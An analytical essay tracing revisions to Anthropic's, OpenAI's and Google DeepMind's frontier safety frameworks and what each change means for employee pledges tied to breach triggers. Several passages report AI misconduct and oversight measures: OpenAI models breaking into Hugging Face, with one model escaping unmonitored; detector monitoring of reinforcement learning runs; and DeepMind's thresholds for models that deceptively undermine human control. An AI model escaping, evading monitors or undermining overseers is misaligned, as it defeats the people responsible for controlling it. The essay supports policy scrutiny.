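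The difference between the columns grows with the danger. For models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet the industry standard as well. For models that help well-resourced teams make new weapons, the industry standard is a strong argument that even those teams couldn't misuse or steal the model. That would probably require about Security Level 4, the second-highest level on a scale devised by the research organization RAND. In the company column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and policy recommendations for governments. GovAI specifically notes that Anthropic turned Security Level 4 from a requirement into a recommendation.

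Version 3.0 keeps ASLs only as labels for safeguards already in place. For future models, Anthropic prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, because it found lists of controls too rigid.

Much of what remains is in two new documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals with dates for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", though it will publicly grade its progress and will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of the company's models and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term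 Benefit Trust must approve it too.

An appendix contains three clauses about competitors, but only two can require Anthropic to delay. Those two apply to models that have crossed the policy's threshold for automating research. Under the first, Anthropic will delay as needed if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Under the second, it will delay until it matches its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the third, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

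Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are level, and one of the competitors is careless. Neither of the delaying clauses applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. Many people would consider this the most likely state of the race. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop in this situation if its own safeguards were inadequate.

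### The reasons and the dispute

Besides the danger of falling behind, Anthropic cited its experience from two and a half years of using the policy. It had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, stronger models were available. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus toward competitiveness and growth.

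The highest safety levels were also unachievable. RAND had described its top security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It instead changed the policy openly before reaching those levels.

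Anthropic was already close to one of the old policy's thresholds when it rewrote the policy. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had identified and mitigated the main risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic met part of this requirement anyway by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

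Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. He defends it by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. On this view, the policy was useful because it made the company prepare. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function" and says that to meet ASL-3 it built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about weapons. Karnofsky also thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

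Critics complain that Anthropic presented the policy as unconditional and that people relied on it. Karnofsky concedes much of this. He writes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause alone if it had to, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much a warning in the body of a document excuses a bolder sentence at the top.

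They also differ over timing. The warning concerned a world where other developers weren't keeping similar commitments. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, where a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. A critic could say that the company gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Anthropic could reply that the alternative was to rewrite the rule later, with a finished model waiting for release, which would have looked far worse.

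The argument from preparation also has a weakness, because a threat to stop work makes people build safeguards only if they believe the company would stop. Once staff have seen the company remove a requirement because it was too hard, the next hard requirement will motivate them less. Anthropic's best evidence on the other side is ASL-3, which it implemented, at what it calls reasonable cost, while the old promise was in force. That shows the promise worked for safeguards of reasonable cost, but not whether it would have worked for more expensive ones.

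GovAI's reviewers are between the two camps. They describe their initial reaction as "rather negative" and say that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. But they stress that the company isn't lowering any existing safeguard, and they count the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the promise to match better safeguards elsewhere as compensation. Their distinction is useful to employees because version 3.0 removed a promise about future models but didn't change the protections for existing ones.

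### Redefining automated research

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often than any other since February 2026. It also determines when the two delaying clauses apply and when Anthropic must obtain outside review.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at the point where one model could fit "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different, because doubling research effort doesn't usually double progress.

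In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning and gave an example. If computing power grows by a factor of 3 in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective scale increases ninefold. Twice that rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would have to increase by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

The new definition has two branches. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, and for that two conditions have to hold together:

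- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still faster acceleration.

Anthropic said on its update page that this revision didn't significantly change the substance, but acknowledged in the changelog that it "involves some substantive changes". The first branch and the word "expects" make the threshold easier to reach, while ruling out the productivity reading makes it harder. Anyone who had based a pledge's trigger on the February wording would have had to work out which effect was larger.

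Version 3.4 is easier to classify. Anthropic kept the comparison with progress without AI and added a requirement that progress be twice as fast as in the company's best stretch of at least three model generations before AI contributed much to its research.

Suppose Anthropic's fastest progress before AI helped was 10 points a year on some index of capability. The easy gains have since run out, and human researchers alone would now manage 5 points a year. With AI they still achieve 10. That is double the rate without AI, so it meets the first condition in version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require 20 points a year.

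Anthropic describes this case in its changelog. If the overall pace is steady because AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the company sees no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". The second condition also changed. The trend must now seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

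Both edits make the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made them as models were getting near it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect, had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. In November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

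Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. The February text covered models that significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new text covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold is now wider because the harm only has to be comparable to COVID-19, but also narrower because the model has to supply one particular kind of help. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about.

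In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the expertise route a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He no longer reads such thresholds literally. He expects the lab to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and says it will probably treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. He accepts that companies should sometimes loosen a rule, since a rule that can't be loosened will never be strict, but he wants a much higher bar when a pending event prompts the change. He argues that thresholds should hold even when a crossing doesn't seem to count, "because that is what commitments are for".

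This is a problem for a breach trigger, even on the charitable reading. A lab that behaves as Mowshowitz predicts might make sensible decisions every time and still give its employees no fixed rule that they could say it had broken.

### Reviewers, trustees and protection for staff

The 2026 versions also gave people outside management more ways to check what it does. Version 3.0 requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers models past the automated research threshold and the public copy is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

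Anthropic has also arranged reviews on weaker terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Version 3.2 strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust when it chose reviewers. Since April, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for the choice, and the Trust can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. The Trust also receives regular briefings. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust hadn't requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report and thought it should request one next time.

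Smaller edits reduced the checks inside the company. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticize each draft Risk Report. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has promised to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, but it doesn't say that the feedback must come from separate people. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted final report. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic's stated reasons are that the company is growing and that some facts relevant to risk are too sensitive to share so widely. In return, it must now disclose each redaction in the public version. If several hundred employees sign a pledge, many of them may no longer see the evidence they need to decide whether to act.

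Employees can report suspected violations anonymously or by name, and at least one recipient of the reports must be an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must investigate, give the board quarterly updates and protect the person who reported. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published a separate policy on noncompliance and retaliation, which added reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something would count as a violation. A cautious signer could do this before deciding that a trigger had been met.

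### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust cannot veto changes, but it is entitled to appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic must publish each new version on or before its effective date, record the differences in the changelog and keep the current version on its website.

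The procedure therefore doesn't require the company to warn employees, consult them or wait for their objections. The company can remove a commitment with no advance notice and explain why in a changelog entry.

Some changes don't require a new version of the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the meaning of a vague phrase can change while the text stays the same. Anthropic can also change the goals in its Roadmap, which is separate from the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one such change. The company had aimed to find flaws in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. It met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap. A pledge that cited the goal in the live Roadmap would then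 have referred to something no longer there.

The company can also do more than its policy requires. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it chooses. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Two days after the announcement, the policy page still showed version 3.4.

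### Where this leaves someone who relied on the old text

An engineer might have joined Anthropic in the summer of 2025 partly because the company had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and told friends they would resign if it broke that promise.

Anthropic removed the promise on February 24, 2026. The policy had always allowed amendments, so the engineer had no breach to resign over. Old versions remain on the website, so the engineer can prove what Anthropic used to say, but nothing in the policy keeps an old version in force for people who joined under it. The noncompliance process wouldn't help either. Anthropic would also be following its policy if it later trained a dangerous model with weak safeguards while a careless rival kept pace.

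The engineer could still feel misled, and how fair that is depends on what they read. The opening sentence of version 2.2 had no exceptions, but the company announced in the next sentence that it was updating the policy, and according to Karnofsky, that version also included the warning about other developers. A careful reader was therefore warned that the promise could change, but someone who got only a summary from a recruiter or a newspaper probably wasn't.

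In place of the promise, the engineer has regular Risk Reports, a Trust with more power to call in reviewers, and the right to criticize the company's safety in public. These make it easier to find out what Anthropic is doing and to object, but they don't oblige it to stop. If the engineer had wanted the promise's removal to count as a reason to leave, they would have had to write that into their own commitment before February 24, because Anthropic's text contained nothing they could invoke afterward.

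## How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have changed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often than Anthropic. OpenAI published a beta of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, and version 2 on April 15, 2025. Although it was OpenAI's only revision, version 2 replaced nearly every rule in the beta that an employee could have cited in a pledge. Google DeepMind published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

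### The limits OpenAI started with

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Autonomy covered models that could copy themselves or do AI research without human help. Each model got two ratings in each area, one without safeguards and one with them.

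OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) based two limits on the second rating. The company could release a model only if it was rated medium or below in every area, and could continue developing it only if it was rated high or below in every area.

A model that could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a biological weapon, for example, was rated high. OpenAI could keep training it but couldn't release it until safeguards brought the rating down to medium, perhaps by restricting access to trusted users. If a model was still rated critical with its safeguards in place, OpenAI also had to stop developing it, except for work that made it safer.

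Someone drafting a pledge could have turned this into a short trigger, such as "OpenAI releases a model that it rates high with safeguards in place." OpenAI still controlled the ratings, and it called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. But once it announced a rating, anyone could compare that rating with what the company did next.

### What version 2 replaced

OpenAI's change log lists twelve changes without grading them. The last column below comes from comparing the two texts.

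| Subject | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only models rated medium or below with safeguards | Models with High capability need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Harder to check |
| Development | Only models rated high or below with safeguards | Models with Critical capability need such safeguards during development, and OpenAI halts until it has specified a Critical standard | Clearer halt, vaguer restart |
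| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to other policies | Looser |
| Self-copying | Enough for a critical rating | Research topic with no limit attached | Looser |
| Critical cyber threshold | Attacks on "all software projects" | Attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
| Misaligned models | One sentence | A set of safeguards, some for internal use | Stricter |
| Competitors | No exception | Safeguards may drop if a rival is careless | Looser |
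| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | Looser |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two capability levels. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part. Only models rated medium or lower could be released, but requiring a rating below high would have set the same limit.

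The larger change is in what the levels measure. Under the beta, OpenAI's testers ran the same dangerous-capability tests before and after adding safeguards, and the second result decided whether the company could release the model. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed". A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test, which lowers its rating, but anyone who gets around the refusals can still use the model's full capability.

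In version 2, the level describes what the model can do, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk. An internal committee then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

This is probably a better way to protect people, but it is much worse as a trigger for a pledge, because nobody outside the committee can say what counts as sufficient. OpenAI suggests measuring, for instance, how much effort expert testers need to defeat the safeguards. It doesn't say how much effort is enough, and it warns against treating its examples as a definitive checklist. If testers defeated a model's safeguards after forty hours, employees could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient or OpenAI had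 breached its framework.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch finds the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic had made a similar trade-off six months earlier, when it replaced prespecified tests with an affirmative case for safety.

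### Where the thresholds moved

OpenAI also rewrote the thresholds, and not all in one direction.

For biological and chemical weapons, the beta treated a model as critical if it enabled *anyone* to create a known threat. Version 2 drops that wording. It mentions known threats under High, for models that help people with a basic technical background, and keeps Critical for the most dangerous novel agents and for models that can carry out the whole process of making a weapon without people. A model that could guide an amateur through making a known pathogen would have been critical in 2023, with limits on its further development. In 2025 the same model would be High, and OpenAI could keep training it as long as its security met the High standard.

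In a smaller edit, OpenAI tightened the High threshold by comparing a model's help with the tools people had in 2021. If it used current tools as the baseline, every new release by OpenAI or a rival would raise that baseline, and a very capable model could seem to add little.

OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The beta required a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model would ever do. The framework now requires a model to do this only in many hardened systems. In both versions, a model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

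OpenAI split autonomy into several parts. It still tracks self-improvement, but has raised the threshold for calling a model critical. Under the beta, a model was critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to get twice as much out of the same computing power. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold speedup in AI progress. OpenAI's example of the speedup is a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, that takes four weeks instead of the twenty it would have taken at the 2024 pace. The faster pace also has to last for several months, so OpenAI could be certain that a model had met this second condition only after months of very rapid progress. The first condition is meant to give earlier warning.

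In 2023, OpenAI also counted a model as critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, or steal its own weights. OpenAI has since moved these abilities to a new group called Research Categories, which it studies without setting limits. If self-copying becomes a serious risk, OpenAI's listed response is to make it a Tracked Category. Anthropic had likewise turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint. Within six months, both companies had removed a firm rule that an employee worried mainly about models escaping could have relied on.

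OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories. It says that much of the relevant information is classified and that anyone building such a weapon would need fissile material and specialized equipment, so it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

### Removing persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In the beta, a high rating meant that a model could persuade people about as well as someone who changes a whole country. A critical rating meant that it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI described that ability as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

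In April 2025 OpenAI introduced five criteria for a Tracked Category. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. The company said that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed solutions from society at large. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to the company's rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

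Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but doesn't think that excuses OpenAI from having its own. He cites the beta's critical threshold to show how serious OpenAI once thought the danger could be. He also put the question to OpenAI's o3 model and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a Research Category.

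OpenAI could have kept its top threshold for persuasion and dropped the lower ones. Its criteria fit some kinds of persuasion poorly, because a slow decline in the quality of public debate is hard to measure and has no obvious moment of harm. But a model rated critical under the beta framework could persuade an official to hand over secrets, and that harm would be immediate.

The rules that now cover persuasion govern what users may do with a released model. OpenAI may enforce them well, but they don't require the company to hold back a model that has become too persuasive. A pledge tied to the beta's limits would have covered that case.

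### OpenAI's competitor clause

The beta's limits on release and development had no exception for what rivals did. Version 2 added one. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must meet these conditions:

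- OpenAI assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what already exists. If anybody can get a bioweapon recipe from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's strict filters stop very few attackers. Loosening the filters then adds little danger, while keeping them may annoy legitimate biologists.

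The first condition gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because a careless rival raises the existing risk and any further increase looks small by comparison. The third condition sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on the careless rival's safeguards. If the rival's filters stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still be the more protective of the two. OpenAI would also have to argue that the drop didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, but it makes that assessment itself.

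The public acknowledgment is much more useful to employees. OpenAI has promised to tell a wider audience than METR proposed in 2023. METR also wanted an admission that scaling was no longer safe, which OpenAI has not promised. Still, an announcement would be public, so signers wouldn't need a leaked document to know that it had happened.

OpenAI's public summary of the change describes the exception slightly more narrowly than the framework does. In the summary, the exception applies when another developer "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework developing one is enough, so a rival's unreleased model could count.

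Version 2 mentions competitors in a second place, which is easier to miss. When the committee judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models. This passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything. OpenAI might say that any real lowering of its standards would still have to go through the competitor clause, which is a natural reading of the two passages together. But "sufficiently minimize" has no fixed level, so the committee could find weaker safeguards sufficient, partly because of a rival's model, without anyone being sure that it had lowered the standard.

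### Who decides at OpenAI

The committee, called the Safety Advisory Group, is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews the test results, says whether a model has crossed a threshold, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

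Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes the group's final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

Most of this was already in the 2023 text, but some of the checks were stronger then. Leadership would consult the board about appointments to the group, and the board would receive documentation without having to ask (OpenAI, 2023). Version 2 mentions neither. In the 2023 text, OpenAI also promised to make reports and decisions visible internally, with redactions. Under version 2, employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive material. They can also report suspected violations, which OpenAI must investigate.

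OpenAI amends the framework the same way it makes other decisions. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. In the beta, OpenAI asked whoever proposed a change to submit the evidence both for and against it. That was a good rule for anyone worried about convenient edits, but it isn't in version 2. OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year, but a review can leave it unchanged.

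This process does not require OpenAI to warn staff before it changes the text, although the company did give some notice in 2025. On February 7, about two months before version 2 appeared, OpenAI (2025) disclosed that it was revising the text to refine its thresholds and mitigations. Employees could have guessed from this that the limits might change, but not that OpenAI would remove persuasion or add a competitor clause.

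### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced another revision on August 18, 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face and preliminary evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023. The basic design, with its thresholds and advisory group, did date to 2023, but OpenAI had replaced the ratings and most of the threshold wording in 2025.

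OpenAI described the change more mildly in its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it used the verb "evolve". It wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and that the new text would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It gave no date and didn't say which commitments it would keep.

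It did describe new rules that already applied. Automated detectors now had to monitor any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) or evaluation in which a model at or above the level of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used tools. If the detectors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

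OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. These measures are expensive, and the 30-minute rule is more precise than anything in version 2. But OpenAI published them in a blog post rather than in the framework. If it stopped monitoring next month, it would break the rule in the post but not necessarily the framework, so a pledge that cites only the framework might not be triggered.

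OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 framework. On September 28, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for the safety documentation OpenAI thinks developers should complete before continuing a frontier training run, and said a framework to codify them was in progress. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, still assesses models against version 2's categories and levels.

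The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. It then reached that level with the old text still in force. OpenAI hadn't promised to update it first, and there is a case for applying the existing rule to a dangerous model instead of rewriting the rule first. But anyone who had counted on having more detailed rules for Critical models in time would have been disappointed. OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

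### The dispute over the preparedness team

The people who apply a framework can also change while the wording stays the same. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the report as saying that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and for cyberattacks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

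OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The OECD, in the account cited earlier, describes the dissolution as a fact, although OpenAI disputes it.

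The two sides agree that senior people in different teams now handle different risks, but disagree about whether those people still count as a team. The stronger objection in Constantin's article is that no single team has the whole picture any more, though OpenAI would presumably reply that Jain has it.

Whichever description is fairer, the change probably didn't breach the framework. The beta had made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for running the evaluations, maintaining the ratings, looking for unknown dangers and sending a monthly report to leadership and the board. Version 2 gives the team no role by name and assigns oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, working with the leader of the safety organization. The reported breakup might have triggered a pledge tied to the 2023 text, but it would not have triggered one tied to the 2025 text.

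Staff changes also matter more under version 2 than they would have under the beta, because version 2 relies heavily on judgment. A new team will apply a rule that a model must score below 50 on a test much as the old team did, but it may in good faith reach a different answer from the same evidence when the rule is that safeguards must be sufficient. Leadership could also replace the whole Safety Advisory Group over a year or so by not reappointing its members, without changing the framework's text.

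### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes an ability that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Version 1.0, published on May 17, 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The autonomy threshold, for example, described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware.

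Google DeepMind runs early warning tests, which are meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a threshold. When a model reaches the alarm level, staff draw up a response plan. In version 1.0, the company aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. These numbers are specific, like those in Anthropic's first policy, but Google DeepMind presented them as an aim, so a late test would not have broken a promise.

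Version 1.0 also described security levels, which protect a model's weights from theft, and deployment levels, which limit misuse. It didn't specify which level each threshold required, so an employee could have known that a model had crossed a threshold without knowing what protection the company had to apply.

Version 2.0, published on February 4, 2025, filled much of that gap. Google DeepMind gave each threshold a recommended security level based on RAND's scale, with the highest recommendations for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Models that reach a misuse threshold also need a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available. This is a definite condition on release, although the company appoints the people who decide whether it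 has been met.

The same revision weakened the language about stopping. Under version 1.0, if a model set off the early warnings before its protections were ready, the company *would* put deployment or development on hold, or take extra steps such as more precise tests. Under version 2.0, the response plan *may* include a hold. Version 1.0 didn't strictly require a hold, but it did require one of these responses, whereas version 2.0 only describes an option the company would have had anyway.

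Version 2.0 also has a broader competitor clause than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind presents its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The argument is that securing one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from another company. That is a fair point about theft, but the clause applies to the framework's protocols in general. It also doesn't commit the company to announcing that it has relied on the exception or to staying more careful than the least careful developer. Signers at Google DeepMind could find that the company had set a protocol aside, citing its rivals, without violating the framework.

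### Misalignment and manipulation at Google DeepMind

Version 2.0 dropped the separate autonomy area and added a section on deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The section's thresholds concern instrumental reasoning, which here means a model's ability to work out that evading or undermining its overseers would help it reach a goal. At the first threshold, the model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out its seriously undermining human control. The company proposes automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as protection. At the next threshold, monitoring might no longer be enough, and the company was still researching what to do instead. The section describes a research program more than a commitment, so it contains very little that a pledge could cite.

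In version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind went further on both misalignment and manipulation. It extended its safety case reviews, which had covered external launches, to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research, because a model that can do much of a lab's research could cause serious harm even if no customer uses it. This change is valuable for a pledge because it gives employees something to act on before release.

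Google DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. OpenAI had dropped the broader subject of persuasion five months earlier, partly because it didn't meet OpenAI's criteria for measurable, immediate harm.

Version 3.1 followed on April 17, 2026, and uses Tracked Capability Levels alongside the Critical ones. In 2025, the phrase "a capability level in the Frontier Safety Framework" could only refer to a Critical Capability Level, but it might now include a Tracked one. A pledge that names Critical Capability Levels avoids this ambiguity, but it won't cover anything the company promises only at the Tracked levels.

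### How the two companies compare

OpenAI loosened its framework most where compliance with the beta had been easiest to check. It removed the ceiling on ratings and the limits on persuasive and self-copying models. It tightened the rules on cyberattacks and on misaligned models inside the company, and kept one clear instruction to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. Google DeepMind has moved more steadily toward covering new dangers and attaching protections to them, but it started with weaker language, and in 2025 it further weakened its promise about pausing by changing "would" to "may".

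Google DeepMind's framework therefore covers more, but OpenAI's has at least one sentence that is easier to enforce, which is probably more useful for a pledge. A threshold for manipulation is of limited use to signers if the company has only said it may stop in response.

Neither company needs its employees' consent to change its framework. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after a group appointed by leadership makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has internal councils approve response plans, and one of them, the AGI Safety Council, periodically reviews how the company implements the framework. The framework is more specific about who approves a response to a dangerous model than about who approves an edit. Anthropic's board at least has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes. OpenAI's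 and Google DeepMind's procedures have no equivalent step, so signers there would have even less chance of learning about an edit that weakens the framework before it took effect.

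## Choosing a commitment that a trigger can rest on

Safety frameworks contain promises alongside forecasts, goals and advice to other companies, sometimes within one row of a table. A breach trigger works only with the promises. The sample trigger, "the lab trains past its stated threshold without its stated safeguards", doesn't distinguish promises from the rest, because safeguards that a company only recommends are also "stated".

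To find out what a sentence promises, a drafter can identify who must act and at what threshold, who decides whether the threshold has been met, which safeguards are required, what the deadline is, and which exceptions apply. If the sentence leaves any of these open, the company can settle it later in whatever way suits it.

The table does this for one clause from each company's current text: version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

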